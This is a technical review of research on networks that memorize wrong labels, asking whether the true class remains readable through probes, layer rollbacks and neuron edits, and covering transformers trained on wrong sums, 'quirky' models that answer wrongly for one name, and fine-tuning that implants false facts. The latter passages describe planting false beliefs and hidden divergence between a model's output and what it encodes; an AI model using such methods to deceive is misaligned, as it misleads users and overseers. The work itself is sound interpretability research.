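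The researcher would need to repeat this long after the network has fitted every label, because collapse is a prediction about the end of training. Accuracy that drifts down towards 11% would support collapse, while accuracy that levels off well above 11% would support a lasting signal. Cluster size alone would not settle the question, because a probe's accuracy depends on the gap between the mislabelled cats and trucks relative to their scatter, and it can stay the same if both gap and scatter shrink tenfold.

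## Changing the network to bring the true class back

A probe added by the researcher can show that a layer's features contain the true class, but the rest of the network may be unable to turn those features into the right answer. An intervention tests this by changing part of the network, such as its final weights, and checking whether the network's own output improves.

After such a change, the output for the cat labelled "dog" may stay "dog", switch to "cat", or switch to a third class such as "frog". Only "cat" counts as recovery. Most experiments report either accuracy on new pictures or how many wrong labels the network stops giving, and neither is a recovery rate. If the researcher used correct labels to make the change, the network may have learned the true class from those labels rather than recovered it.

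### Replacing the final classifier

The final classifier's weights form a matrix W with one row per class, and the classifier also adds a constant, or bias, to each class's score. VeLPIC is linear too, so Ketha and Ramaswamy could put its class directions v₁, …, v_K straight into the network:

W = [v₁ v₂ … v_K]ᵀ, with all biases set to zero

The edited network makes the same predictions as VeLPIC applied to the last hidden layer. In the convolutional networks, which have 250 units in that layer and ten classes, the edit changes only 2,500 weights and ten biases.

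For example, suppose a layer has three features: one typical of cats, one typical of dogs, and one that responds to an unusual detail in a few photographs. The mislabelled cat has the values 3, 1 and 1. The trained classifier's "cat" score is the first feature, and its "dog" score is the second feature plus three times the third, so "dog" wins by 4 to 3. The detail is rare, so it barely affects the main direction of the pictures labelled "dog". If VeLPIC's "cat" direction follows only the first feature and its "dog" direction only the second, "cat" wins by 3 to 1.

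In most of the seven combinations of network and dataset, applying the edit at any point in the later part of training immediately raised accuracy on new pictures. The edit required no correct labels, because VeLPIC's directions come from the given labels. It also didn't require choosing a layer, unlike the best-layer probe results.

The main exception was ResNet-18, which the edit often made less accurate, especially at lower corruption degrees. Its best probe results came from early layers, and Ketha and Ramaswamy have no method for transferring those results to the output. A user would need some correctly labelled pictures to know whether the edit had improved or reduced accuracy.

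The edit shows that a classifier of the same form as the network's own, fitted to the same noisy labels, can do better on new pictures. Ordinary training moves away from the weights of such a classifier because they fit the wrong labels badly, which makes the loss high. The edit is not independent evidence about what the features contain, since its accuracy equals VeLPIC's by construction.

Some of the edited networks had probably stopped giving many of the wrong labels too, judging by their agreement with the given labels. But Ketha and Ramaswamy did not measure how many of the mislabelled pictures the edited networks assigned to their true class.

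They also made the edit at epoch 40 and then trained for another 60 epochs on the same noisy labels, with one run for each setting. Accuracy on new pictures typically rose at the edit and then declined in many cases, though usually not as far as it would have without the edit. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost little accuracy at low and moderate corruption. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network soon returned to roughly the accuracy it would have had without the edit, and the fully connected network at 80% corruption ended up less accurate than it would have been without it. A decline is unsurprising because the edit makes the loss on the wrong labels high again, and further training reduces it.

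### Retraining on labels from MASC

A probe on a hidden layer can also be used to correct the training labels. In their first paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced every training label with MASC's prediction, then trained the network that had memorized the wrong labels further on the new ones. This method can use information from any layer, and the probe does not have to be linear.

The procedure uses a fifth of the test set, with its correct labels, to choose the layer for MASC and to decide when to stop training, which runs for up to 30 epochs. Accuracy was measured on the remaining four fifths, which were not used for either choice, and it improved in many cases.

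Retraining can help more when MASC corrects many wrong labels and makes few correct ones wrong. For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at 40% corruption, the share of wrong labels fell from 36% to about 13%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at the same corruption level, at least 39.4% of the new labels were wrong, compared with 39.6% before.

If the Fashion-MNIST network fitted its new labels completely, it would output the true class for about 79% of the mislabelled pictures. However, Ketha and Ramaswamy report accuracy on new pictures rather than these, and early stopping may have prevented a complete fit.

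The set-aside pictures could also have been used for early stopping during the original training run. Early stopping is a strong baseline, as it did better than MASC for the fully connected network on MNIST at 80% corruption. In a second version of the experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted MASC to the true labels of the whole training set. Any gain there could come from the correct labels, and someone who had those labels could train the network on them instead.

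### Rolling layers back to an earlier epoch

A network's earlier weights are another source of information. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) redrew half the training labels at random and trained networks for up to 1,000 epochs. They then reset the final network's layers, one at a time, to their weights from an earlier epoch, leaving all other layers unchanged.

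In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, resetting only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch brought accuracy on new pictures to more than 90% of its highest value during training. The three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights, so they could still classify pictures well when they received better features.

The original paper on this experiment reports that early layers worked best with weights from late in training, while later layers had more useful weights at an earlier stage, before they memorized. Later descriptions conflict, and Ketha and Ramaswamy's first paper states the opposite, that rolling back early layers restored accuracy and rolling back later ones did not. Stephenson and colleagues found results similar to the original in AlexNet and ResNet-18. Rolling back AlexNet's last layer recovered much of its lost accuracy, and in ResNet-18 the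 last two layers had an effect. The final layer they tested in ResNet-18 worked best with its random starting weights, perhaps because a residual connection carries features past it.

They chose this experiment because of an earlier measurement of the features. They grouped the pictures with redrawn labels by true class and calculated how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups at each layer. In the early and middle layers of the fully trained VGG-16, these pictures were about as separable as correctly labelled ones, and separability increased with depth. In the last few layers it fell, while the groups formed by the wrong labels became easier to separate. Because this result comes from the mislabelled pictures themselves, it is better evidence than accuracy on new pictures that the earlier layers keep their true class. However, it measures how separable whole groups are, not which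 class each picture receives, so it does not give a recovery rate.

The rollback results also don't show how the network classified the mislabelled pictures afterward. Accuracy on new pictures could rise even if the network still classified every memorized cat as a dog. The earlier weights required no clean data because they came from training on the same noisy labels, but a user would need some correctly labelled pictures to choose which layer to roll back and to which epoch.

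### Retraining one layer on correct labels

The rollback experiment in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* tracked the mislabelled pictures and gave a different result. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, returning one of the last layers to its weights from an earlier epoch had little effect on how often the network gave the wrong labels, even when the whole network at that epoch had fitted fewer than 20% of them. Some other layers mattered more, but these varied with the architecture and dataset and tended to matter for correctly labelled pictures too.

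The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, since one measured accuracy on new pictures and the other measured how well the network fit wrong labels. They also used different amounts of noise (50% against 10%) and trained for different lengths of time (up to 1,000 epochs against 50).

In a stricter test on ResNet-9, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong label for nearly 100% of the mislabelled pictures. The new weights had never been trained on those pictures, so the other layers must have held the information needed to produce the wrong labels. None of the layers for which this happened was individually necessary for memorization.

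Retraining the last layer on correctly labelled pictures amounts to fitting a linear probe to the penultimate features with true labels, then testing it on unseen mislabelled pictures. This probe gave "dog" for the cat labelled "dog", so its recovery rate was close to zero. That agrees with the results from class centres and neighbour votes in other ResNets.

A score near zero does not rule out a slight shift towards the true class, because training a probe only on correctly labelled pictures does not teach it to use such a shift.

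A few layers behaved differently. When the researchers retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, the network at one point gave the wrong label for over 70% of the mislabelled digits, but for less than 10% by the end. They point out that this does not prove that the fifth layer had stored the wrong labels. Many settings of a layer's weights can fit the correctly labelled digits, and only some of them reproduce the wrong labels on the others. The published accuracies do not show whether the network classified the mislabelled digits correctly once it stopped giving them the wrong labels.

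### Switching off neurons

In the same study, the researchers looked for a smaller unit of memorization. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, they searched for the neurons that mattered most to each prediction and set them to zero one at a time until the prediction changed. They favoured neurons that mattered for the chosen picture but not for a random batch of others. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel, the output of one filter across the picture, as one neuron.

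Changing the prediction for a mislabelled picture required removing an average of 5.1 neurons, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures, removing fewer than ten was enough. Accuracy on the rest of the training set also stayed about 10 points higher on average after removing the neurons for a mislabelled picture than after removing those for a correctly labelled one. The important neurons were spread over many layers, in a similar pattern for both groups.

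This intervention used no correct labels, but it does not measure whether the network recovers the true class. The search stopped as soon as the network predicted any class other than the given label, so an image of a cat labelled "dog" could have ended up classified as a frog.

The researchers also designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that reserves neurons for memorization. Some neurons in each layer are always active, and each training picture has a few assigned neurons that are active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the researchers switch off all the assigned neurons. The table shows the results with 10% of the labels wrong.

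| Dataset | Wrong labels given, before | Wrong labels given, after | Accuracy on new pictures, before | Accuracy on new pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

The study does not report how many mislabelled pictures then received their true class, but a simple calculation suggests that most did. Suppose that the network, with the assigned neurons off, treats mislabelled pictures like new ones. On CIFAR-10 it would then misclassify 17.3% of them. Because the given label is a random choice among nine wrong classes, the network's answer would match it in a ninth of those cases, or 1.9% of all mislabelled pictures. The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The measured rates are close to these, although the CIFAR-10 rate is somewhat higher. If the assumption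 holds, the network gave the true class for roughly 80% of mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10, 90% on SVHN and 99% on MNIST.

The method uses no correct labels, so the always-active neurons must have learned the classes from noisy ones. But it deliberately gives the network other neurons in which to memorize the wrong labels. A network trained with ordinary dropout at a comparable level still fitted 99.5% of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels, and these results don't show that its class features could be separated from its memorized labels as cleanly.

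### Training on other data

A network can also forget memorized wrong labels through further training, without any edit. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split each training set in half and gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in each half. They trained a network until it fitted every label in the first half, then continued training on the second half alone. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the first epoch of this further training after which the network never again predicts the example's given label.

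On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-9 quickly forgot the wrong labels from the first half but retained a large share of the correct ones throughout. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture chosen at random, forgetting time ranks the mislabelled one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the epoch at which the network first learned each label. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 87% and 70%, though a measure based on how many epochs the network predicted each picture's given label during the first stage reached 90%.

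How quickly the network forgets depends on the learning rate. A large network can fit the second half without forgetting the first if the rate is very small, and can forget nearly everything if it is very large. Maini and colleagues got consistent results with rates similar to those of the original training.

This experiment and the single-layer retraining both used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, so their results can be compared. Training only one layer on correct labels did not remove the wrong answers, but training all the layers removed them quickly, even though a tenth of the new labels were also wrong. This fits the conclusion that several layers hold the information behind each wrong label.

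Maini and colleagues explain the forgetting with a linear model of two classes. Let a positive score w·x mean "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let yⱼ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Training on the second half adds a multiple of yⱼxⱼ to the weights w for each example j, so the score of an old example m changes by

Σⱼ cⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ · xₘ)

where every cⱼ is positive. The mislabelled cat shares the average pattern of its group with many cats in the second half, so its product with each of them tends to be positive, and each pushes its score towards "cat". A correctly labelled example of a rare kind has no such relatives there. Its products average about zero, so the network keeps its label for longer. With enough further training, the network forgets the rare example too.

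In this model the mislabelled cat returns to its true class because there are only two classes. But the theorem assumes that the second half contains no wrong labels. The image experiments had wrong labels in both halves, and most of the datasets had ten or more classes. In those experiments, Maini and colleagues measured only whether the network stopped predicting the given label, not which class it predicted instead.

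They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They list ten sentences whose labels the model no longer predicted by the third epoch on the second half, and all ten had been mislabelled in the original dataset. One describes a piece as brilliant but is labelled "negative". Since there are only two possible labels, the model had returned all ten sentences to their true class.

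Even a full return of the true class would not prove that the network had kept it while giving the wrong label, because the second half of CIFAR-10 contains 25,000 other pictures, enough to learn what cats look like from scratch. A useful control would be to train a new network on the second half alone and record how soon it gives the true class for the mislabelled pictures in the first half. If the network that had memorized the wrong labels did so much sooner, it must have kept features that helped.

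## Language models trained on wrong answers

The steps of a sum are known, unlike the steps for recognizing a cat in an image, so researchers can look for them inside a network that has memorized a wrong answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reason to Rote* with small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which here were digits, symbols or words. The researchers trained the models from scratch on questions, 5% of which had wrong answers.

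### Sums and two-step questions

In the first task, the model adds two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Du and colleagues used 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 new ones for testing. To make a wrong answer, they drew a random number that differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training set might give 7143. Correct addition can't produce any digit of that answer, so the model has to memorize it.

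The second task uses questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text states separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a new question, the model has to work out the intermediate person, here Drew, and then look up that person's crush. There are 20 possible answers. Du and colleagues trained the model on 6,400 of these questions, 320 of which had a randomly chosen person as the answer, and kept 1,600 others for testing.

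At the end of training, both models gave nearly all the wrong answers they had been taught but still answered nearly all new questions correctly. In contrast, the image classifiers trained with much more label noise became less accurate on new pictures as they memorized the wrong labels.

For the sums, Du and colleagues scored only the first digit, because it largely determines the rest. When they gave the model the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, it produced the remaining digits almost perfectly, although it had never seen that sum's correct answer. One digit still leaves a thousand possible answers, so the model must have been able to calculate the rest.

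During training, the models also gave correct answers before they memorized the wrong ones. By step 4,000, the addition model had trained on each wrong answer about 200 times, at 2,048 sums per step, but it still gave the correct first digit for nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums. This share began to fall, and memorization began, only after step 5,000. The relational model went through the same two stages, although it never gave the correct answer to 100% of the mislabelled questions.

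### The correct answer inside a model that has memorized

Du and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the finished addition model, whose four layers they number from 0 to 3. At layer 2, the top-ranked digit was the correct one for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized one for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

Layer 3 is the last layer, so the lens gives the same result there as the model's output. The lens's 0% at this layer therefore confirms that the model had memorized the wrong answers, but a probe might still find the correct digit in the features.

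The 50% at layer 2 is well above the 22% or so that always guessing "5" would achieve. That guess does fairly well because sums in the middle of the range are the most common. But layer 2 may not contain the finished sum. A carry from the hundreds column changes the first digit in about half of all sums, so a layer that added only the two leading digits would also be right about half the time. Du and colleagues point out that a linear probe could reach 50% by learning these digit combinations itself. The logit lens is not trained, so the partial or complete sum it finds must come from the model.

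The lens shows almost no sign of the wrong answer at layer 2. The layer's guess matches the memorized digit for 10% of the sums, which is close to the 7% or so expected by chance if its incorrect guesses were spread evenly over the seven other possible digits. The model may already encode the wrong answer there in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

For the relational questions, Du and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the true answers to 80% of the mislabelled questions and tested them on the other 20%. At layer 5 of the eight-layer model, the probe gave the true answer for over 30% of the held-out questions, compared with 5% by chance. Since the model had memorized nearly all the wrong answers, this is roughly the rate at which the probe recovered true answers that the model itself did not give.

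The test used only 64 questions, 20% of the 320. The probe answered around twenty correctly, compared with about three expected by chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Its accuracy could well be higher with more data. The probe had 256 examples to learn 20 people, while the probe for new questions had 1,280, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Du and colleagues also fitted probes to the wrong answers. These are random, so a probe can predict one for a held-out question only if the model has already retrieved it at that layer. Probe accuracy began to rise at layer 4 for the wrong answers and at layer 2 for the correct answers to new questions. In both tasks, the model seems to start computing the correct answer before it retrieves the memorized one.

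### Removing the intermediate person

The two answers could still come from separate processes that happen to run in the same model. To test whether the memorized answer depends on the correct calculation, Du and colleagues removed the intermediate person from the features of the relational model:

1. Fit a linear probe that identifies the intermediate person from the features at one layer.
2. Remove the part of the features that lies along the directions the probe uses. For a single direction u of length 1, the feature vector h becomes h − (h·u)u.
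3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is below 10%. This typically took no more than three rounds.
4. Put the edited features back into the model, run the remaining layers, and record the probability of the answer.

The edit greatly reduced the probability of the correct answer on new questions, as expected. It also reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answer on mislabelled questions, less strongly but still substantially, especially at layer 2.

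Removing Drew made the model worse at recalling the wrong answer to the question about Adam, so Du and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the first step of the correct calculation, identifying Drew, when it retrieves the wrong answer. The model could instead have stored the whole question together with the wrong name, without identifying Drew, but then removing Drew would have had no effect. Reusing the first step would also explain why the calculation survives memorization, since a model that stopped identifying Drew would lose part of what it uses to recall the wrong name.

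The controls leave some doubt about the size of the effect. In these controls, Du and colleagues removed either one random direction or the average vector for the intermediate person. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions in each round, so the main edit may have removed much more of the 256-dimensional features than either control. Removing an equal number of random directions would be a fairer comparison.

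Other interventions suggest that several cues together trigger a memorized answer. Du and colleagues blocked attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In the relational model, blocking the heads that pick up the person or one of the relations sharply reduced performance on new questions but affected recall of the wrong answers less. If the model stored these answers in a lookup table, losing one part of the question should have made the entry impossible to find.

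They also traced which connections in the model contribute most to correct answers and which contribute most to memorized ones. The connections behind correct answers were often a subset of those behind memorized ones. For addition, however, the memorized answers involved so many of the model's connections that they would include most of any smaller set anyway.

### Small changes to existing neurons

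To find what changes during memorization, Du and colleagues compared the finished addition model with a copy saved at step 1,000, which already gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums. One neuron in the saved copy was strongly active when the answer lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. In the finished model it kept roughly this pattern, except on some individual sums. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7564 but was labelled 6108, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

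Du and colleagues call these exceptions outlier heuristics. When they replaced the neuron activations in a higher layer of the finished model with those from the saved copy, the model's support for the memorized answers fell sharply, while its accuracy on new sums barely fell. They don't report how often the model then gave the correct answer to the mislabelled sums.

As in the signal-and-noise model of training, the general pattern survives, and small adjustments for particular inputs are enough to change the output.

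### Model size, noise and the type of task

These four-layer models are tiny by current standards. Du and colleagues also trained a larger model on the sums, using the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They started from random weights, so this model had no pretraining either. Using the logit lens, they again found the correct answer in earlier layers and the memorized one in later layers, so the pattern isn't limited to models with four layers.

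Du and colleagues also kept the noise low, and their results were similar with 2%, 5% and 10% of the sums wrong and with 5% and 10% of the relational answers wrong. At these levels, the correct rule accounts for at least nine tenths of the training answers, so applying it still helps the model fit most of the data. Ketha and Ramaswamy's image classifiers kept the true class in some layers with 80% of the labels redrawn, but Du and colleagues' results don't show whether a transformer would still perform the addition with that much noise.

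A sum also has exactly one correct answer, which the model can calculate by a rule that works for every other sum, while no such rule exists for recognizing cats in photographs. The intermediate steps that the transformer reuses may have no counterpart in an image classifier, which can memorize a cat photograph labeled "dog" by moving its internal representation among those of dogs.

### Fine-tuning on correct, stereotyped and random labels

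Most language models in use are first trained on very large amounts of text and then fine-tuned, which means trained more briefly on chosen examples. Fine-tuning on wrong answers therefore starts from features the model already has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how different labels affect such features in the pretrained model OLMo 2 7B. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

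He fine-tuned copies of the model on the same 20,000 conversations and added about 2,000 judgments of news articles. The copies differed in how he labelled the articles:

- Correct labels matched the real author.
- Stereotyped labels called the more formal half of the human articles and the more formal half of the AI articles "AI".
- Random labels had no relation to the text.

Half of the stereotyped labels were right by chance, so like the random labels, they carried no information about who wrote an article. Another copy of the model learned to make an unrelated judgment about the articles' topics.

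Laubrock measured the models' answers on new texts with d′, a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 means the model performs at chance, and a d′ of 1.4 means it orders about 84% of such pairs correctly. A negative d′ means it orders most pairs incorrectly.

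| New texts | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training articles | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Linear probes fitted to the true authors did about as well on every copy tested as on the original model, even though the answers differed so much. On the chat messages, their d′ was 1.42 before fine-tuning and between 1.32 and 1.45 afterwards. On the newspaper articles, it was 3.14 before fine-tuning, the highest value possible with so few texts, and between 2.93 and 3.14 afterwards. Laubrock did not run this analysis on the copy that learned the unrelated task.

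He also fitted probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. Their d′ barely fell at the tokens of the text itself, but it fell much more in the later layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For newspaper articles, d′ at that last token fell by 2.09 after training on correct labels, 0.86 after training on random labels, and 0.22 after training on the conversations alone. Fine-tuning, even on random labels, had therefore mainly changed how the model turns the text's features into an answer.

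The random-label result does not show that a true class survived memorization. The original model's answers were already at about chance on these texts, with d′ between −0.14 and −0.07, so the random labels didn't hide a distinction that its answers had previously shown. Laubrock also trained the model for only one pass through the added judgments, whereas Du and colleagues' addition model needed more than 200 passes before it began to memorize. A large pretrained model may need far fewer, but Laubrock took all his measurements on new texts, so he did not test whether his model had memorized any of the wrong labels.

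The probes' success also depends little on the language model, because much of the information is already in the input, as with handwritten digits. A classifier based only on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and a probe on the input tokens, before the network processed them, reached 1.48 on the chat messages.

Training on correct labels made the model's answers better on news but worse than chance on chat messages, where the probes still did well. To find out why, Laubrock fitted a probe to news articles in the original model and applied it to the chats. This probe also ordered the chats the wrong way round. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels had apparently taught the model to use an existing feature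 that separates human from AI news, even where that feature is misleading.

### Systematic errors for one name

A model trained on random labels has no consistent wrong answer to learn. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used systematic errors instead. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong rule if it contained "Bob".

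In the addition set, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "3012 + 2473 = 6485", the model learns to answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". The model's answers are correct for Alice, so a probe can learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's own answer. The model's answers are wrong for Bob, so a probe gives the correct answer there only if it learned to detect the correct answer rather than what the model is about to output.

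They measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUC scores for telling true statements from false ones. The ceiling comes from a probe fitted to correct answers for Alice, and the floor from one fitted to Bob's wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method still recovered 75%. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

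That average combines very different results across tasks. The same method recovered 92% for judging whether a review was positive, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. For two sets, on capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the share recovered has little meaning.

Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer for Bob, whereas probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The correct answer was still readable even at the last layer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a new probe there to correct answers on Bob's prompts, it reached an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. But a probe fitted to Alice's prompts could point in the wrong direction for Bob's.

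How the researchers fine-tuned the models mattered less. Most experiments used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adjusting all the weights instead lowered the best method's share on the hard questions from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model.

This is strong evidence that a model can give wrong answers while its features encode the right ones. But the same fine-tuning rewards correct answers whenever the name is "Alice", which favors keeping those features. No comparable reward preserves the true class of the cat labelled "dog", which never appears in training with its true label. Bob's errors also follow a simple rule, so the model can produce them without memorizing each one. Finally, Mallen and colleagues tested the probes on questions that were not used for fine-tuning.

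### False facts that change the internal signal

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this protection by training models on false facts without rewarding the true version anywhere. They then probed the features for those facts. For one fact, they had another language model write documents that treated 450°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake, when it is 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time, mixing 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

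The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others contradicted the data about earlier events. The rest were either subtle technical errors or obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's features at layer 35 to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. They counted a pair as reversed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

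For most facts other than the obvious falsehoods, the probe reversed a large share of the pairs. In the cake example, a reversal means that the probe classifies "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. The internal signal had changed along with the output, unlike in the middle layers of Mallen and colleagues' models.

The training data may explain the difference. Mallen and colleagues' models had to give right or wrong answers to the same kind of question, depending on the name. Slocum and colleagues' documents repeated one false fact in many forms, such as news articles and textbooks, and nothing in the fine-tuning depended on the true fact. But the probes also differed. One was fitted to answers from the same task and the other to general knowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

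A reversed probe doesn't prove that the model has lost the true fact. Slocum and colleagues got similar reversals without any training, by stating the false fact in a persuasive prompt. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must still have been able to produce the true fact. The prompted models often returned to it when another model argued against the false one. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the false fact when challenged in the same way, except when it was obviously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

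In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) also put wrong information in the prompt, giving models examples with wrong labels and reading out an answer from each layer. Up to a certain layer, these answers were about as accurate as with correctly labelled examples, but after it their accuracy fell. This looks like the late switch in the addition model, but that model had memorized its wrong answers in its weights, whereas these models only saw wrong labels in the prompt, so removing the examples undoes the effect.

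Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on 20 false and 20 true facts at once. They fitted linear probes that had to classify the implanted false facts as false and true facts as true, whether or not the true facts were implanted. The test covered 60 topics, including 20 with no implanted facts. They trained each probe on all but one topic and tested it on the one left out.

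These probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events give little evidence about whether a true answer survives, because the model had never learned what really happened. The original training data did contradict the false versions of the earlier events, so those three misses are better evidence that fine-tuning can make a linear probe unable to distinguish a false fact from a true one.

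Where the stricter probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than falsehood. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and that one probe relied partly on features related to how normal a text seems. The implanted true facts were meant to control for this, since their documents were also synthetic. But documents explaining an unexpected claim may differ in tone from documents reporting a familiar fact, and the probe could use that difference even if the model no longer encodes which version is true.

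## Whether a readable true class is knowledge the output hides

When a probe finds "cat" in the features of a photograph that the network classifies as "dog", someone could make four claims about the result, each needing more evidence than the one before. The strongest is that the network knows the photograph shows a cat.

| Claim about the cat labelled "dog" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The features contain information about the true class | Some probe, however complex, predicts the true class of held-out memorized pictures better than the given label alone would allow |
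| A simple probe can read the true class | A linear probe or neighbour vote can do the same, and its score does not come from memorizing the labels it was fitted to |
| The network computes with the true class | Changing that part of the features changes the network's own output |
| The network knows the answer and outputs another | The features favour the true class more reliably than any score based on the output does, and the output was supposed to give the true class |

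### Why presence is a weak claim

The pixels of a photograph determine its class, at least for a viewer who can recognize what it shows. A layer that keeps enough detail to reconstruct the photograph therefore also contains its class. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from features that have lost no information about the input.

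Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A trained network computes its features from the pixels alone, so

I(true class; features) ≤ I(true class; pixels)

No layer can contain more information about the class than the photograph does, so finding some of that information in a hidden layer doesn't show that the network has recognized anything. It does rule out complete collapse, in which all pictures labelled "dog" have identical features.

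In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes fitting a probe as a way to estimate this mutual information. Some researchers have argued for using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate. But a complex probe may do much of the recognition itself, so its success reveals less about what the network has done with the photograph.

### Whether the probe does the work

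Even a simple probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang measured this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the features of an early language model called ELMo. They also made a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

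selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the second probe's higher score on the control shows that it is much better at memorizing.

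The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Differences in probe accuracy between layers can therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorize from each layer.

For pictures, the obvious control is to give each one a new random label. This is useful when researchers score a probe on the same pictures they fitted it to. For example, they could use it to find how much of MASC's 99.3% recovery rate on AlexNet, with true labels, came from the probe memorizing labels. The control doesn't help with held-out pictures, because no probe could predict their random labels.

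The random labels have to be new, because a network that has memorized wrong labels may encode them in its features, and a probe could then score well on those labels without memorizing anything itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar problem for language models. The method it tests scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective of the methods compared. The paper therefore questions the assumption that features can't help with a task if its labels are random.

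*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different objection. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, but in real text it can be either. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it a poor imitation of the real task.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of anything larger than a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one example. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and fitted new probes. All 50 original probes at the main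 layers did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

The same idea would work for memorized pictures, with the given label in place of the position. A researcher could shuffle the true classes among the mislabelled pictures that share the label "dog". A probe that had only detected the given label would do equally well with the real and shuffled classes.

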